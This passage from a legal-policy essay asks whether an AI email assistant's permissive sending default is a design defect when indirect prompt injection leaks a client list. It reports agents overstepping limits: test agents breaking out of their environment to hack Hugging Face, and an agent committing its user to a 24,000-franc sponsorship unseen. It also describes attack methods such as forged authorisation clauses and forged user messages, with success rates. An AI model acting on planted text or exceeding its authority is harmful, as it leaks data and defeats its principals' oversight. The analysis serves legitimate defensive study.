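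All of the successful attacks behind the Fable 5.1 coding result were on requests that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered. Opus 4.8 answers when a filter for cybersecurity misuse blocks a request to Fable 5.1. None of the attacks succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This fallback is also a default, and customers are unlikely to think about it when they compare products.

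Classifiers rarely interrupt legitimate work. In Anthropic's earlier tests on 10,000 real actions by its employees' coding agents, the reviewing classifier wrongly blocked 0.4%, and the agent could usually find another way to finish the task. The classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user authorised. In most of the real cases it missed, it identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent.

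Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested a harder case, writing 4,200 pairs of ordinary business emails that differed in one clause. In one version, the clause claimed that someone had already authorised the assistant to act; in the other, it was neutral. Neither version contained the commands that classifiers usually look for. Two Meta classifiers, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, where guessing scores 0.5. These scores are AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random attack above a random harmless email.

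The classifiers may still be useful. They were given only the email, which doesn't show whether the user really gave permission. A reviewer that also receives the user's request, as Anthropic's does, has more information. But scanning incoming mail with a classifier wouldn't be enough to make it safe for a platform to give an assistant free use of the mailbox.

Training that helps against one attack can also do harm elsewhere. The researchers compared a Llama model with SecAlign, a version that Meta had trained to resist injection. Neither model sent anything in response to 4,300 older, human-written attacks. When the user had asked only for a summary and an email claimed prior authorisation, the ordinary model sent a reply 54.0% of the time and SecAlign 88.2%. SecAlign also replied to the neutral emails much more often, so the training may have made it more likely to send messages in general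 rather than more susceptible to claims of authorisation.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

A more ambitious approach is to assume that planted text will sometimes fool the model and to prevent that text from determining what the agent does. The best-known example is CaMeL, which turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted version of Python. A separate interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and enforces rules about where it may go.

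Suppose the employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail. The program fetches the messages, summarises them and displays the result. It contains no instruction to send anything, and a stranger's email can't add one, because the program treats the email only as data. If the employee instead asks the assistant to send a price list to everyone who requested one, the program does contain a sending step. The interpreter tracks that the addresses came from outside and can apply a rule about what may be sent to them. The Frontier Model Forum describes CaMeL's guarantees as deterministic, because they don't depend on recognising an attack.

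The guarantee covers the agent's actions, not the truth of what it reads, so a false statement in an email can still end up in the summary. The main drawback is in tasks where the right next step depends on an outsider's message. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's refund example, an agent that takes no direction from incoming mail would ignore a genuine approval along with the forged ones. Someone also has to write the rules, and because a small firm is unlikely to do it, the platform would have to supply them as defaults.

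The 2025 paper *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* collects several designs with the same aim, including one in which the agent fixes its list of actions before it reads anything untrusted. Meta's "Rule of Two" is simpler and works as a check on a whole product. It allows an unsupervised agent to meet at most two of three conditions, which are roughly the ones Willison identified. The email assistant would fail this check, but the platform could meet the rule by limiting the assistant to mail from trusted senders, restricting what it can read or where it can send, or having a person supervise it. The Forum mentions a ban on combining all three conditions as an option for higher-risk uses, and warns that such limits can make an agent less useful.

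### Why no fixed policy stops every attack

A platform might respond that prompt injection is unsolvable, so no design would have prevented the leak. OpenAI has admitted that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give the most careful version of the argument and include a short proof in their appendix.

Suppose an agent receives an email stating that a manager has approved sending a file to a supplier. The manager may have approved it, or an attacker may have invented the approval. If the agent has checked everything it can and still sees exactly the same information in both cases, it must send the file with the same probability, *p*, in both, whatever policy it follows. It makes a mistake with probability *p* if the approval is fake and 1 − *p* if it is real. These add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or higher. The agent can stop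 every attack of this kind only by also blocking every honest request that looks the same.

The proof applies only where two such worlds exist, and the researchers say it doesn't show that they exist in every deployment. The agent could tell the worlds apart if it could verify the sender's identity cryptographically, check the claim against the firm's records, or ask the user. The researchers also argue informally that attackers can invent new stories without limit, while each check covers only some of them. That seems right for an agent with broad duties, but it is less convincing for an assistant with one job, because the platform can list the few actions that would do serious damage.

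Their experiment shows how badly an agent can do without such checks. In each of 150 scenarios, the user had asked only to read mail, and an AI attacker tried to make the assistant send something. The attacker knew the assistant's instructions and had three independent runs of up to 15 emails, with feedback after each one. It succeeded 96.7% of the time, and its first email worked in 61.4% of cases. The most common method was to forge an earlier message from the user. The best emails, unchanged, also worked against three other models between 63.3% and 92.6% of the time.

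The 96.7% figure counts any unauthorised email as a successful attack, even a harmless acknowledgement, so it isn't a rate of data leaks. The researchers had also instructed the assistant to send email directly when it judged this appropriate, without writing a draft or asking the user. Requiring a draft and requiring the user's approval are two of the safer defaults a plaintiff would propose. The figure therefore measures how an assistant with a permissive default performs against a persistent attacker, and it gives a platform little support for claiming that a stricter default would have made no difference.

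### Limiting the damage

In the proof, every mistake counts equally, regardless of the harm it does. But holding back an honest email may only delay the firm by an hour, while sending its client list to a stranger can't be undone. A platform can therefore accept many minor mistakes to avoid serious ones. It can let the assistant label messages and write drafts freely, since the user can reverse both, and have ordinary software stop it from sending attachments to new addresses. The assistant will still misjudge some emails, but those errors won't be able to cause this particular leak.

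Even a plain instruction can help. In another of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's tests, a colleague's email asked the agent to do a task its principal had authorised and to write to an outsider, which the principal had not authorised. The agent wrote to the outsider 65% of the time with GPT-5.2, 34% with GPT-5.4 and 6% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the principal added that external messages needed sign-off, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two, and all three still did the authorised work. The test involved no attacker, and a determined one could forge the sign-off. A platform that enforced the same rule in software wouldn't have to rely on the model to follow it, and the test suggests the rule need not interfere with the rest of the job.

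Defaults may matter most when a customer has just installed the product. The researchers also tested how models respond to requests outside what the user delegated. The models carried out about 30% to 36% of these requests when they had no history to learn from, and between 7% and 25% after a series of legitimate requests had shown them the usual scope. A new customer's assistant has no such history, and new customers are also the least likely to have changed a setting.

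Suppose an attacker sends one planted email to each of the platform's 100,000 firms, and the platform's model follows 0.1% of such emails, the rate for single attacks on Fable 5.1. About 100 assistants would try to send out a client list. If the platform required approval for new addresses, and employees approved dangerous requests as often as the testers in Anthropic's study did, about 86 of those lists would still leak. If the software refused to send to any address that an employee hadn't added beforehand, none would leak by that route. The actual number of attempts could be much higher or lower than 100, because every firm uses the same model and the same email might work at almost all of them or almost none. That makes a strict limit more valuable, since it is the only one of these safeguards that doesn't depend on the model or the employee judging correctly.

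Strict limits are harder to justify for other products. A customer-support agent has to answer strangers, so its platform can't hold every message to a new address. The platform could instead restrict the agent's access to private data, giving it only the product manuals and the record of the customer it is writing to. A platform has its best argument against strict limits when it sells an agent to read everything, write to anyone and run overnight, because every effective limit then removes something the customer paid for.

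## Does American product liability law reach agent software and leaked data?

A feasible safer design helps a claimant only if product liability law applies. A court would have to accept that the email assistant is a product and that a leaked client list is a kind of harm this law compensates. Claimants can argue more strongly that the assistant is a product than they could five years ago. Harm is the bigger obstacle, because a leak usually causes financial loss or distress without injuring people or damaging their property.

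As of December 2026, no victim of a leak caused by indirect prompt injection is known to have sued an agent platform, a deployer or a connector maker in an American court. The nearest dispute that Bush and Gray describe in *Prompt Injection Hacking* is *OpenEvidence v. Doximity*, in which a medical information company sued a competitor it accused of typing prompts into the company's AI tool to extract trade secrets. The company later dropped the trade secret claim, and the case is on hold for mediation. Any prediction about the email assistant therefore rests on rulings about chatbots, social media and ordinary data breaches.

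### Is an agent a product?

Section 19 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Other things, such as electricity, count if their distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible personal property. Services don't count, even when a business sells them.

An email assistant isn't tangible, so the claimant would have to argue that it is similar to a tangible product. The claimant would say that the platform sells the same assistant to 100,000 firms, none of which can redesign it, much as a manufacturer sells a water heater. The platform would answer that its customers pay for continuing access to software that runs on the platform's computers and changes often, which sounds more like a service.

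Courts used to favour the platform's side. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people ate poisonous mushrooms after relying on a guidebook, and a federal appeals court held that the book's ideas weren't a product. The judges suggested in passing that software that fails to work as designed might be one. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), another appeals court held that an algorithm for estimating the risk of releasing a defendant before trial wasn't a product under New Jersey law, partly because it offered information and recommendations.

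*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) is the most important ruling for AI. A mother sued the maker of the Character.AI chatbot after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, the company argued that strict product liability didn't apply because its chatbot was software, not a tangible good. A federal judge in Florida rejected that argument in May. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions within it, such as what the chatbot's characters said.

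That distinction suits a claim about a permission default. The client on the leaked list objects that ordinary software let the assistant send the email to a stranger, not to how the email was worded. Allowing that is a design choice and expresses no idea. The platform could point out that the attack consisted of words, but so did the harmful conversations in *Garcia*, and the judge reasoned that the alleged design defects had made those conversations possible.

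*Garcia* has limits as a precedent. A trial judge decided it on a motion to dismiss, so she assumed that the mother's allegations were true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeals court could review the ruling.

The social media cases support arguments on both sides. In 2023 a federal judge in California examined the platforms feature by feature and let some product liability claims proceed because she found those features more like tangible property than like ideas. The same year, a state judge in *Jacobs v. Meta* called Facebook "more akin to a service than a product" but did not rule on its individual features. The feature-by-feature approach would help a claimant here, since a permission default is a single identifiable feature.

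In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and Google liable for harming the mental health of a woman who had used their platforms as a child. Kumar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Consumer Rights in India*, treat the verdict as a useful framework for design defect claims and note that both companies are expected to appeal. But the jury decided a negligence case, because the judge had dismissed the strict product liability claims in 2023. The verdict is good evidence that jurors will blame a company for how it designed software, including features such as autoplay, but it doesn't establish that the software was a product.

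No court has decided whether an AI agent is a product, and the recent lawsuits over agents may not require a court to decide. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A legal nonprofit sued OpenAI in September under California's computer crime law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which three other groups joined, targets OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. Days later, California's attorney general sued OpenAI under the same unfair competition law, seeking $2,500 for each violation, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent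 Breaches* (2026). These suits concern agents that nobody had hijacked, and a penalty paid to the state wouldn't compensate a client whose data leaked.

### Bills that would make AI systems products

Congress could settle the question by statute. The *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify every AI system as a product. People could sue a developer in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings, breaking an express promise about the product, or a defective condition that made the product unreasonably dangerous. The developer would be strictly liable for a defective condition, even if it had taken all possible care and had never dealt with the claimant.

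The bill's definition of "developer" covers anyone who designs, codes, produces or owns an AI system, so it would include a platform that rents its model from another company. The bill also counts "financial or reputational injury" as harm, which would remove the main obstacle to recovering damages for a leak.

The bill would benefit the clients more clearly than the firm. It defines a claimant as any person, including a company, and refers to harm to businesses, but the section that creates the right to sue mentions only individuals, classes of individuals and government lawyers. An individual client could sue, as could a sole trader who used the assistant, but an incorporated firm might not be able to. The bill would also apply to any lawsuit filed after it became law, even over earlier harm, so platforms could face claims over defaults they had already shipped.

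The bill has made little progress. BillTrack50 lists the last action as its referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced. PolicyRisk shows that two more senators signed on in March 2026 but records no votes. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

Other federal proposals fit the email assistant less well, or are at an earlier stage. Hawley told a Senate hearing in September 2026 that agents are, "at the end of the day", a product, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The bill he then introduced with Senator Chris Murphy would instead amend the federal hacking statute. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) reports that the bill would make developers liable if they knew or should have known that their agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions.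 The email assistant probably falls outside the bill, because it used access that the firm had given it and didn't break into anything.

Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the CLAIM Act, a draft by Representative Lori Trahan, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. The clients' position is close to that of such third parties. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators have also drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. Claimants would need to know whether "state AI laws" included ordinary state tort law, since most of their claims depend on tort law.

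The states have been more active. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* counts about 100 AI measures that 38 states enacted in 2025, though these cover many subjects besides liability. A 2025 Rhode Island bill, which didn't pass that session, would have made developers of some AI models liable to non-users when a model did something that would be a tort if a human did it. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, has published a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. A leaked client list falls far short of catastrophic harm, so that bill wouldn't help the firm or its clients.

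Scholars disagree about whether new legislation is necessary. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the Senate hearing that judge-made law is flexible enough to apply old principles to new technology, but he also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that general tort law is already adequate, and that statutes written for one technology become outdated and protect established companies. *Garcia* supports Dickinson on the product question, because a judge reached a workable answer without a new statute. Dickinson's argument is weaker on financial harm, because general tort rules exclude most of the losses from a leak.

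### The economic loss rule

Under the economic loss rule, plaintiffs normally recover purely financial losses in contract, not in tort. The Supreme Court gave the classic explanation in *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), a case about faulty ship turbines that had damaged only themselves. The Court reasoned that a buyer who fears that kind of loss can bargain for a warranty or a lower price, and so doesn't need the protection of tort law.

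Section 21 of the Restatement applies the rule to products. A claimant can recover economic loss only if it results from harm to a person or to property other than the defective product. If a faulty heater burns down the firm's office, the firm can recover for the building and for the profits it lost while closed. If the email assistant instead sends out the client list and a fifth of the clients leave, the firm may lose just as much. But it is hard to point to any damaged property, because the leak copied the list and left the firm's mailbox and its own list intact.

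The firm would have a better claim if a prompt injection had caused the assistant to delete the client list, because the firm could argue that the lost records were "other property". Courts disagree about whether electronic data qualifies.

The firm might also argue that the list was a trade secret and that disclosure destroyed it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court treated trade secrets as property for some constitutional purposes, but using that to avoid the economic loss rule would be a novel argument in a product liability case. Trade secret law mostly helps against the attacker. As Bush and Gray explain, federal law requires the defendant to have improperly acquired, disclosed or used the secret, which is hard to show when an attacker manipulated the platform's product. The firm must also have taken reasonable measures to keep the list secret, and a defendant could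 question whether it did if it had connected the list to an assistant that could email anyone.

The reasoning in *East River* doesn't fit the clients, who never had a contract with the platform and so had no chance to bargain for protection. But courts also restrict financial claims by strangers because the number of such claims could be enormous. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), for instance, California's highest court denied recovery to local businesses that had lost customers when escaping gas drove residents away. The concern about the number of claims is weaker for a client list, which contains a fixed number of names.

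Liability for a data breach depends heavily on which state's law applies. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), hackers stole the records of a medical centre's employees and used them to file false tax returns. Pennsylvania's highest court let the employees sue their employer for negligence over purely financial losses, because the duty to protect the data existed independently of any contract. The same year, in *Community Bank of Trenton v. Schnuck Markets*, a federal appeals court applying Illinois and Missouri law rejected claims by banks that had paid to replace cards and reimburse fraud after a breach at a supermarket chain. The court saw no reason to add to the remedy the banks already had through the card networks' contracts.

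*Dittman* is the more promising precedent for the clients, but the employer in that case had required its employees to hand over their data. The platform never asked the clients for anything, so it would argue that any duty to them belonged to the firm.

### Standing after *TransUnion*

A claimant in federal court also needs standing, which means an injury concrete enough for the court to hear the case. *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) made standing harder to establish for people whose data has been mishandled. The credit bureau TransUnion had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other security threats. The Supreme Court held that 1,853 of them could seek damages because TransUnion had sent their reports to other businesses. The other 6,332 could not, because the false label had stayed in TransUnion's files and a risk of future harm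 wasn't enough by itself.

The clients are closer to the 1,853, because the assistant did send their data to someone. Lower courts then look at who received the data and what it contained. In *McMorris v. Carlos Lopez & Associates* (2021), an employee accidentally emailed colleagues a spreadsheet with other workers' Social Security numbers. A federal appeals court in New York found no standing, because nobody had targeted the data and nothing suggested misuse. Two years later, in *Bohnak v. Marsh & McLennan*, the same court allowed a claim by a former employee whose Social Security number had been exposed to a hacker, comparing the exposure to the old tort of publicising private facts.

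On that approach, it helps the clients that someone planted the email to extract the list. The contents of the list probably matter more. If it held only names and business email addresses, many federal courts would see little risk of serious harm. Tax numbers, bank details or medical notes would probably be enough to show that risk.

Standing doesn't guarantee compensation. In *Pisciotta v. Old National Bancorp* (2007), bank customers whose data had been exposed had standing to sue in federal court but lost because Indiana law didn't treat the cost of credit monitoring as compensable harm. In *Anderson v. Hannaford Brothers* (2011), where thieves had already misused some of the stolen card data, another appeals court held that Maine law could let customers recover the reasonable costs of replacing cards and buying identity theft insurance.

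*TransUnion* binds only federal courts, and many state courts have looser standing rules. A platform can often move a large class action from state to federal court, but if it then shows that the clients lack standing, the federal court normally has to send the case back.

### What the firm and its clients could recover

The table applies these rulings to the email assistant, assuming the claimant can prove the default was defective or careless. It covers only tort claims against the platform.

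| Claimant and loss | Standing in federal court | Strict product liability | Negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm: clients leave | Yes | Very unlikely | Unlikely |
| Firm: cost of investigating and notifying clients | Yes | Very unlikely | Unlikely |
| Firm: list loses its value as a trade secret | Yes | Only on a novel theory | Unlikely |
| Firm: assistant also deletes records | Yes | Possible | Possible |
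| Client: fraud using the leaked details | Yes | Unlikely | In some states |
| Client: paying for credit monitoring | If the risk is serious | Unlikely | In some states |
| Client: fear of misuse alone | Usually not, for damages | Very unlikely | Rarely |
| Client: physical injury, such as an attack by a stalker who found the address | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The firm has larger losses than its clients but a weaker tort claim. Because it bought the assistant, most courts would limit it to whatever its contract allows. Its clients have no such contract, and their best claims depend on where they live and whether a criminal has already used the data.

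Individual claims are also small. Suppose the list names 500 clients, ten of whom lose $800 each to fraud, while another 100 spend $120 each on monitoring. Their losses total $20,000, and no client's loss would cover the cost of a lawyer and an expert witness. If the same planted email worked on 100 firms with similar lists, the total would be $2 million, which might support a class action. But under *TransUnion*, every class member must have standing to recover damages in federal court, so the other 39,000 clients, who only worried about the leak, might get nothing.

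### Why claimants plead negligence

Claimants often plead negligence alongside strict liability, or instead of it, because negligence law doesn't require a product. A court that regarded the assistant as a service could still ask whether the platform had designed it carelessly. The case against Meta and Google reached a jury on negligence after the strict liability claims had failed.

Negligence also gives the clients a better chance of recovering financial loss. *Dittman* was a negligence case. The difference is especially clear in Florida, where the economic loss rule has applied only to product liability since *Tiara Condominium Association v. Marsh & McLennan* (2013). A client there who lost money to fraud might do better to avoid the word "product", although the platform could argue that a complaint about a defective assistant is a product claim whatever the client calls it.

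In exchange, the client has to prove that the platform owed a duty and failed to take reasonable care. The *Garcia* judge found a duty at the pleading stage because the company had released a chatbot that created a foreseeable risk, which the company could control. A platform controls its permission defaults at least as directly. But *Garcia* concerned a death, and courts recognise duties to prevent physical harm much more readily than duties to protect strangers' finances.

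Negligence also calls for different evidence than strict liability, because it concerns the company's conduct rather than the product's condition when the platform sold it. Internal test results, warnings from researchers, decisions to leave a setting alone and replies telling bug reporters that the behavior was intended all become central. A platform that had tested several defaults and documented its reasons would have a better defense in negligence than in strict liability, where its care might not matter.

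Under section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't avoid liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The platform could still argue that the attacker caused the leak, that the firm was partly to blame, or that nobody could have foreseen the leak. The statute also doesn't change the rules on standing or economic loss, so it wouldn't help a client who had only worried about the leak.

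## Is a permissive default a design defect under American tests?

Even if a court accepts that the email assistant is a product and that the leak caused a loss the law compensates, the client on the leaked list must still prove that the assistant's design was defective.

American courts use two main tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if the harm a safer design would avoid outweighs the cost of that design. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) calls the lack of established doctrine for failures of autonomous agents an open challenge, so the best guidance comes from cases about loaders, cars, tires and buses.

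### The two tests and the burden of proof

The leading case on both tests is the Supreme Court of California's *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co.* (1978). Ray Barker was filling in for the regular operator of a high-lift loader, lifting lumber to a second story on a steep slope. When the load seemed to tip, he jumped from the loader, and falling lumber seriously injured him. Barker argued that the loader should have had stabilizing arms, a roll bar and seat belts. The maker blamed his inexperience and the slope, and the jury sided with the maker by 10 votes to 2.

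The court reversed that judgment because the trial judge had told jurors that the loader had to be "unreasonably dangerous for its intended use", which made the claim too hard to prove. It then gave claimants two ways to prove a design defect. A claimant can show that the product failed to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use. Or the claimant can show that the design caused the injury, and the maker then loses unless it proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors may consider how serious and likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what cost and drawbacks that design would have had.

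Under this second test, the maker has to persuade the jury, not just produce some evidence in its favor. The judges reasoned that the maker knows far more than the injured person about what other designs would have cost. They also let jurors judge the design with hindsight, so a maker that took every reasonable precaution can still lose.

Sixteen years later, the Supreme Court of California narrowed its consumer-expectations test in *Soule v. General Motors Corp* (1994). In a collision, a wheel of Terri Soule's Camaro broke loose and, she said, smashed the floor of the car into her ankles. The court held that the trial judge should not have let jurors apply the test, because an ordinary driver doesn't know how a car's frame and wheel bracket should behave in a particular angled crash. But it found that the mistake hadn't affected the verdict, so Soule kept her $1.65 million.

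Under *Soule*, California reserves the consumer-expectations test for cases in which users' everyday experience is enough to show that a design fell below a minimum level of safety. In those cases the maker can't defend itself with expert evidence about the design's risks and benefits. A platform sued under this test couldn't defend a permissive default by arguing that it was convenient, so the choice of test could decide the case.

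Other states put more of the burden on the claimant. Under section 2(b) of the Restatement, a reasonable alternative design must have been available, and leaving it out must have made the product "not reasonably safe". Consumer expectations are only one factor in that judgment. In most states, a claimant now needs plausible evidence of such an alternative to get a design claim to a jury.

A Texas statute requires the claimant to prove that a safer alternative design existed and that the defect caused the "personal injury, property damage, or death" at issue, a list that omits purely financial loss. Under the Texas Supreme Court's *Genie Industries, Inc. v. Matak*, the product's risks must also outweigh its utility, and a judge can sometimes decide that without a jury. Nevada's highest court rejected the alternative-design requirement as unfair in an opinion excerpted in CALI's *Design Defects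 (Socratic Script)*. It reasoned that claimants would have to show an alternative from the outset, even where no reasonable one may exist.

The burden of proof matters more for agents than for loaders because nobody outside the platform knows how often its assistant leaks, and the platform may not know either. If the evidence on that point is evenly balanced, the platform loses under California's second test and the client loses in Texas. A platform that has never measured its leak rate is therefore in a much worse position in California than in Texas.

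### What does an ordinary user expect of an email assistant?

The client would simply say that an employee asked for a summary of the morning's mail and the assistant sent the firm's client list to a stranger. Jurors don't need to understand language models to think this shouldn't happen.

Some California cases support that approach. In *Campbell v. General Motors* (1982), a passenger thrown from her seat on a bus complained that there was no grab bar within reach. She called no expert and relied on photographs of the bus's interior. The Supreme Court of California let her claim go ahead because riding a bus is a common experience. In *Akers v. Kelly Co.* (1985), a loading-dock plate flew apart and injured a worker. A lower appeals court thought that jurors who had never seen such a plate could still conclude that its user would not have expected it to do that.

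The platform would call the same leak a technical failure. It would argue that the case depends on how reliably a language model should resist text written to fool it, and that an ordinary user knows no more about this than Soule knew about wheel brackets. It could also cite a case about a commercial cotton picker, in which an appeals court doubted that an ordinary consumer would know what safety features to expect.

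The client's description seems to fit a permission default better. The parties in *Soule* disagreed about the speed, angle and force of the crash, but the assistant's logs would probably record what it sent and to whom. The complaint also rests on a simple rule, that software shouldn't email strangers without asking, which jurors can judge without knowing why the model followed the planted text.

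*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses a case in which a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the Davos conference. Overnight, the agent agreed on his behalf to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Yao distinguishes the goal the man had authorized from the commitment, which the agent never showed him. Most users would probably make a similar distinction between letting an agent read their mail and letting it send mail.

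Even so, a cautious judge might give the jury only the risk-utility test, because email assistants are new and many people have never used one. A judge would be even more likely to do this for a coding agent or for ServiceNow's teams of agents, which even administrators often don't understand.

Expectations can also fall. If everyone learns from news reports that email assistants leak, a leaky assistant may meet the ordinary user's expectations. A platform could even benefit from its own public warnings, since they would help lower expectations. In California, though, a client who loses on the consumer-expectations test can still win on the risk-benefit test. The *Barker* court refused to let the public's low opinion of a dangerous product reduce the maker's responsibility, and it cited an earlier decision that a lawn mower with an obvious unguarded hole could be defective.

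Marketing can also raise users' expectations. Under comment f to section 2 of the Restatement, jurors may weigh, among other factors, the expectations created by how a seller portrays its product. A platform that advertised its assistant as safe to use unsupervised with an inbox would struggle to argue that users expected leaks.

### Is a different setting an alternative design?

The risk-utility test usually requires a comparison with another design. The client would propose the same assistant with one setting changed, so that it holds messages to new addresses for approval. The platform might reply that this isn't a different design, because the assistant already has the setting and any customer can turn it on.

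That reply helps the client's case. If the setting already exists, the safer version is clearly feasible, and the platform has already paid most of the engineering cost. The platform sold the assistant with the permissive default when it could have sold it with the safer setting on. The client's complaint is about that choice, which applied to all 100,000 firms.

The comparison must also be limited to the default, not the whole product. Suppose, with invented figures, that the assistant saves each firm $3,000 of work a year and causes $200 of expected losses from leaks. If jurors weigh the whole product, the assistant is plainly worth having. But firms would keep most of the $3,000 under a stricter default, so that part shouldn't count in the permissive default's favor. On this point, the New Jersey Courts' model jury instructions quote the legal scholar David Owen, who describes the basic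 question as whether the maker's failure to adopt the particular feature the plaintiff proposes was, on balance, right or wrong.

In Texas, an alternative design must not destroy the product's usefulness. This limit rarely protects a permissive default, because a customer who wants the assistant to send mail unattended can switch off the approval requirement once, in a few minutes. A roll bar that gets in the way, by contrast, does so for every operator.

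The platform could instead argue that the stricter default would prevent few leaks because many customers would switch the approval off. In Anthropic's data, 62% of command-line users had loosened their checks. If the same share of firms switched the approval off, the stricter default would still protect the other 38%, and employees would spend less time answering prompts than if every firm kept it on.

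Claimants can also compare a product with its rivals. In the Texas Supreme Court's *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998), a tire exploded while a mechanic was mounting it. The jury heard that competitors had used a stronger bead, the part that holds the tire to the rim, since the early 1980s, and that Goodrich adopted the design in 1991, a year after making the tire. Agent platforms vary at least as much. By default, Cursor requires approval for each terminal command and OpenClaw doesn't, although OpenClaw's developers would say that their users want a different kind of product.

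### Working through the numbers

The figures in this example are invented, except where it mentions Anthropic's research. With the default as shipped, 0.5% of firms suffer a leak each year, and each leak costs the firm and its clients a total of $40,000. The expected loss is therefore $200 per firm per year. If the default instead held messages to new addresses for approval, the rate would fall to 0.1% and the expected loss to $40, saving $160 per firm per year.

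The safer default costs $21 per firm: $10 in engineering and $11 in employees' time. Employees' time cost about twice as much in the earlier example because that assistant wrote to two new addresses each working day, and this one writes to one. The safer default would have saved $160 per firm, so the platform's permissive default fails the test. Across 100,000 firms, the safer default would cost $2.1 million and prevent 400 leaks a year, avoiding $16 million in losses.

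The next table changes one part of the example at a time.

| Version of the example | Annual saving per firm | Annual cost per firm | Does the shipped default fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $160 | $21 | Yes |
| Two new addresses a day, thirty seconds per check | $160 | $135 | Yes, narrowly |
| Starting risk of 0.05% instead of 0.5% | $16 | $21 | No |
| Employees approve 86% of injected messages | $27 | $21 | Yes, narrowly |
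| Employees approve 93% of injected messages | $14 | $21 | No |
| No prompt; employees enter each new address themselves | $160 | $52 | Yes |

The default passes once the starting risk falls below about 0.066%. At that rate, preventing four-fifths of the leaks saves only $21 (0.066% × 80% × $40,000). Better models could bring the risk down that far, so the same default might be defective one year and acceptable the next. A platform that pays for a more resistant model can therefore ship somewhat looser permissions and still pass.

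The result also depends on the size of the loss. With the original leak rates, the default fails if a leak costs more than $5,250, but courts may disagree about which losses to count. A platform could cite the economic loss rule to argue that lost customers and notification costs should be excluded, even when the claimant is a client who suffered some other kind of harm. If a judge excluded most of the $40,000 on that ground, the default could pass.

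The original figures also optimistically assume that employees catch four in five injected messages. Suppose they approved 93% of them, the rate at which Claude Code users accepted permission prompts in Anthropic's first count. The leak rate would fall only from 0.5% to 0.465%, and the approval prompt would save $14 but cost $21. The default would then pass the test because the proposed alternative would prevent so few leaks.

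That is probably too pessimistic, since most of those prompts were harmless. At the 86% approval rate from Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, the prompt saves $27, slightly more than it costs. At the 95% rate from late in long sessions, it saves only $10, which is less than it costs. The prompt pays for itself only if employees catch at least 10.5% of the injected messages.

Even if the prompt is worth having on average, an individual client may be unable to show that it would have helped. General Motors argued in *Soule* that the crash would have broken the driver's ankles whatever the car's design, and the court agreed that the jury should have been instructed on that theory. The platform could argue that the employee would have clicked "approve". If people approve 86% of dangerous requests, the prompt probably would not have prevented this leak, and a client who has to prove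 causation on the balance of probabilities would lose.

So the client should propose an alternative that doesn't depend on clicks, such as the one in the last row of the table. The software can't write to an address until an employee has entered it, which takes 20 seconds. Some leaks still happen through addresses the firm already uses, so the rate falls only to 0.1%. This default costs more than a prompt but still saves $108 more than it costs, and a tired employee can't approve the leak by reflex.

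The result changes for a firm that writes to many strangers. If each check takes five seconds and the leak rates are unchanged, the approval prompt stops being worthwhile at about 14 new addresses a day. A platform that sells mainly to sales teams could defend its looser default on that basis. A platform that sells the same product to everyone would have more trouble defending it, because it could ask customers at setup how they plan to use the assistant.

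Courts would make much the same calculation in a negligence case, where a company is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. A New York appeal court has said that there is "almost no difference" between the basic elements of negligence and strict product liability claims. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose using an AI system's safety architecture as a stand-in for the standard of care when courts trace responsibility back to people and companies. That architecture would clearly include permission defaults.

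### "We disclosed the danger"

The platform's documentation might state plainly that the assistant can send email without approval and that planted instructions can mislead it. Under the older Restatement (Second) of Torts, that warning could have defeated a design defect claim. Comment j to section 402A allowed a seller to assume that users would read and follow a warning, and a product that was safe if they did so was not defective.

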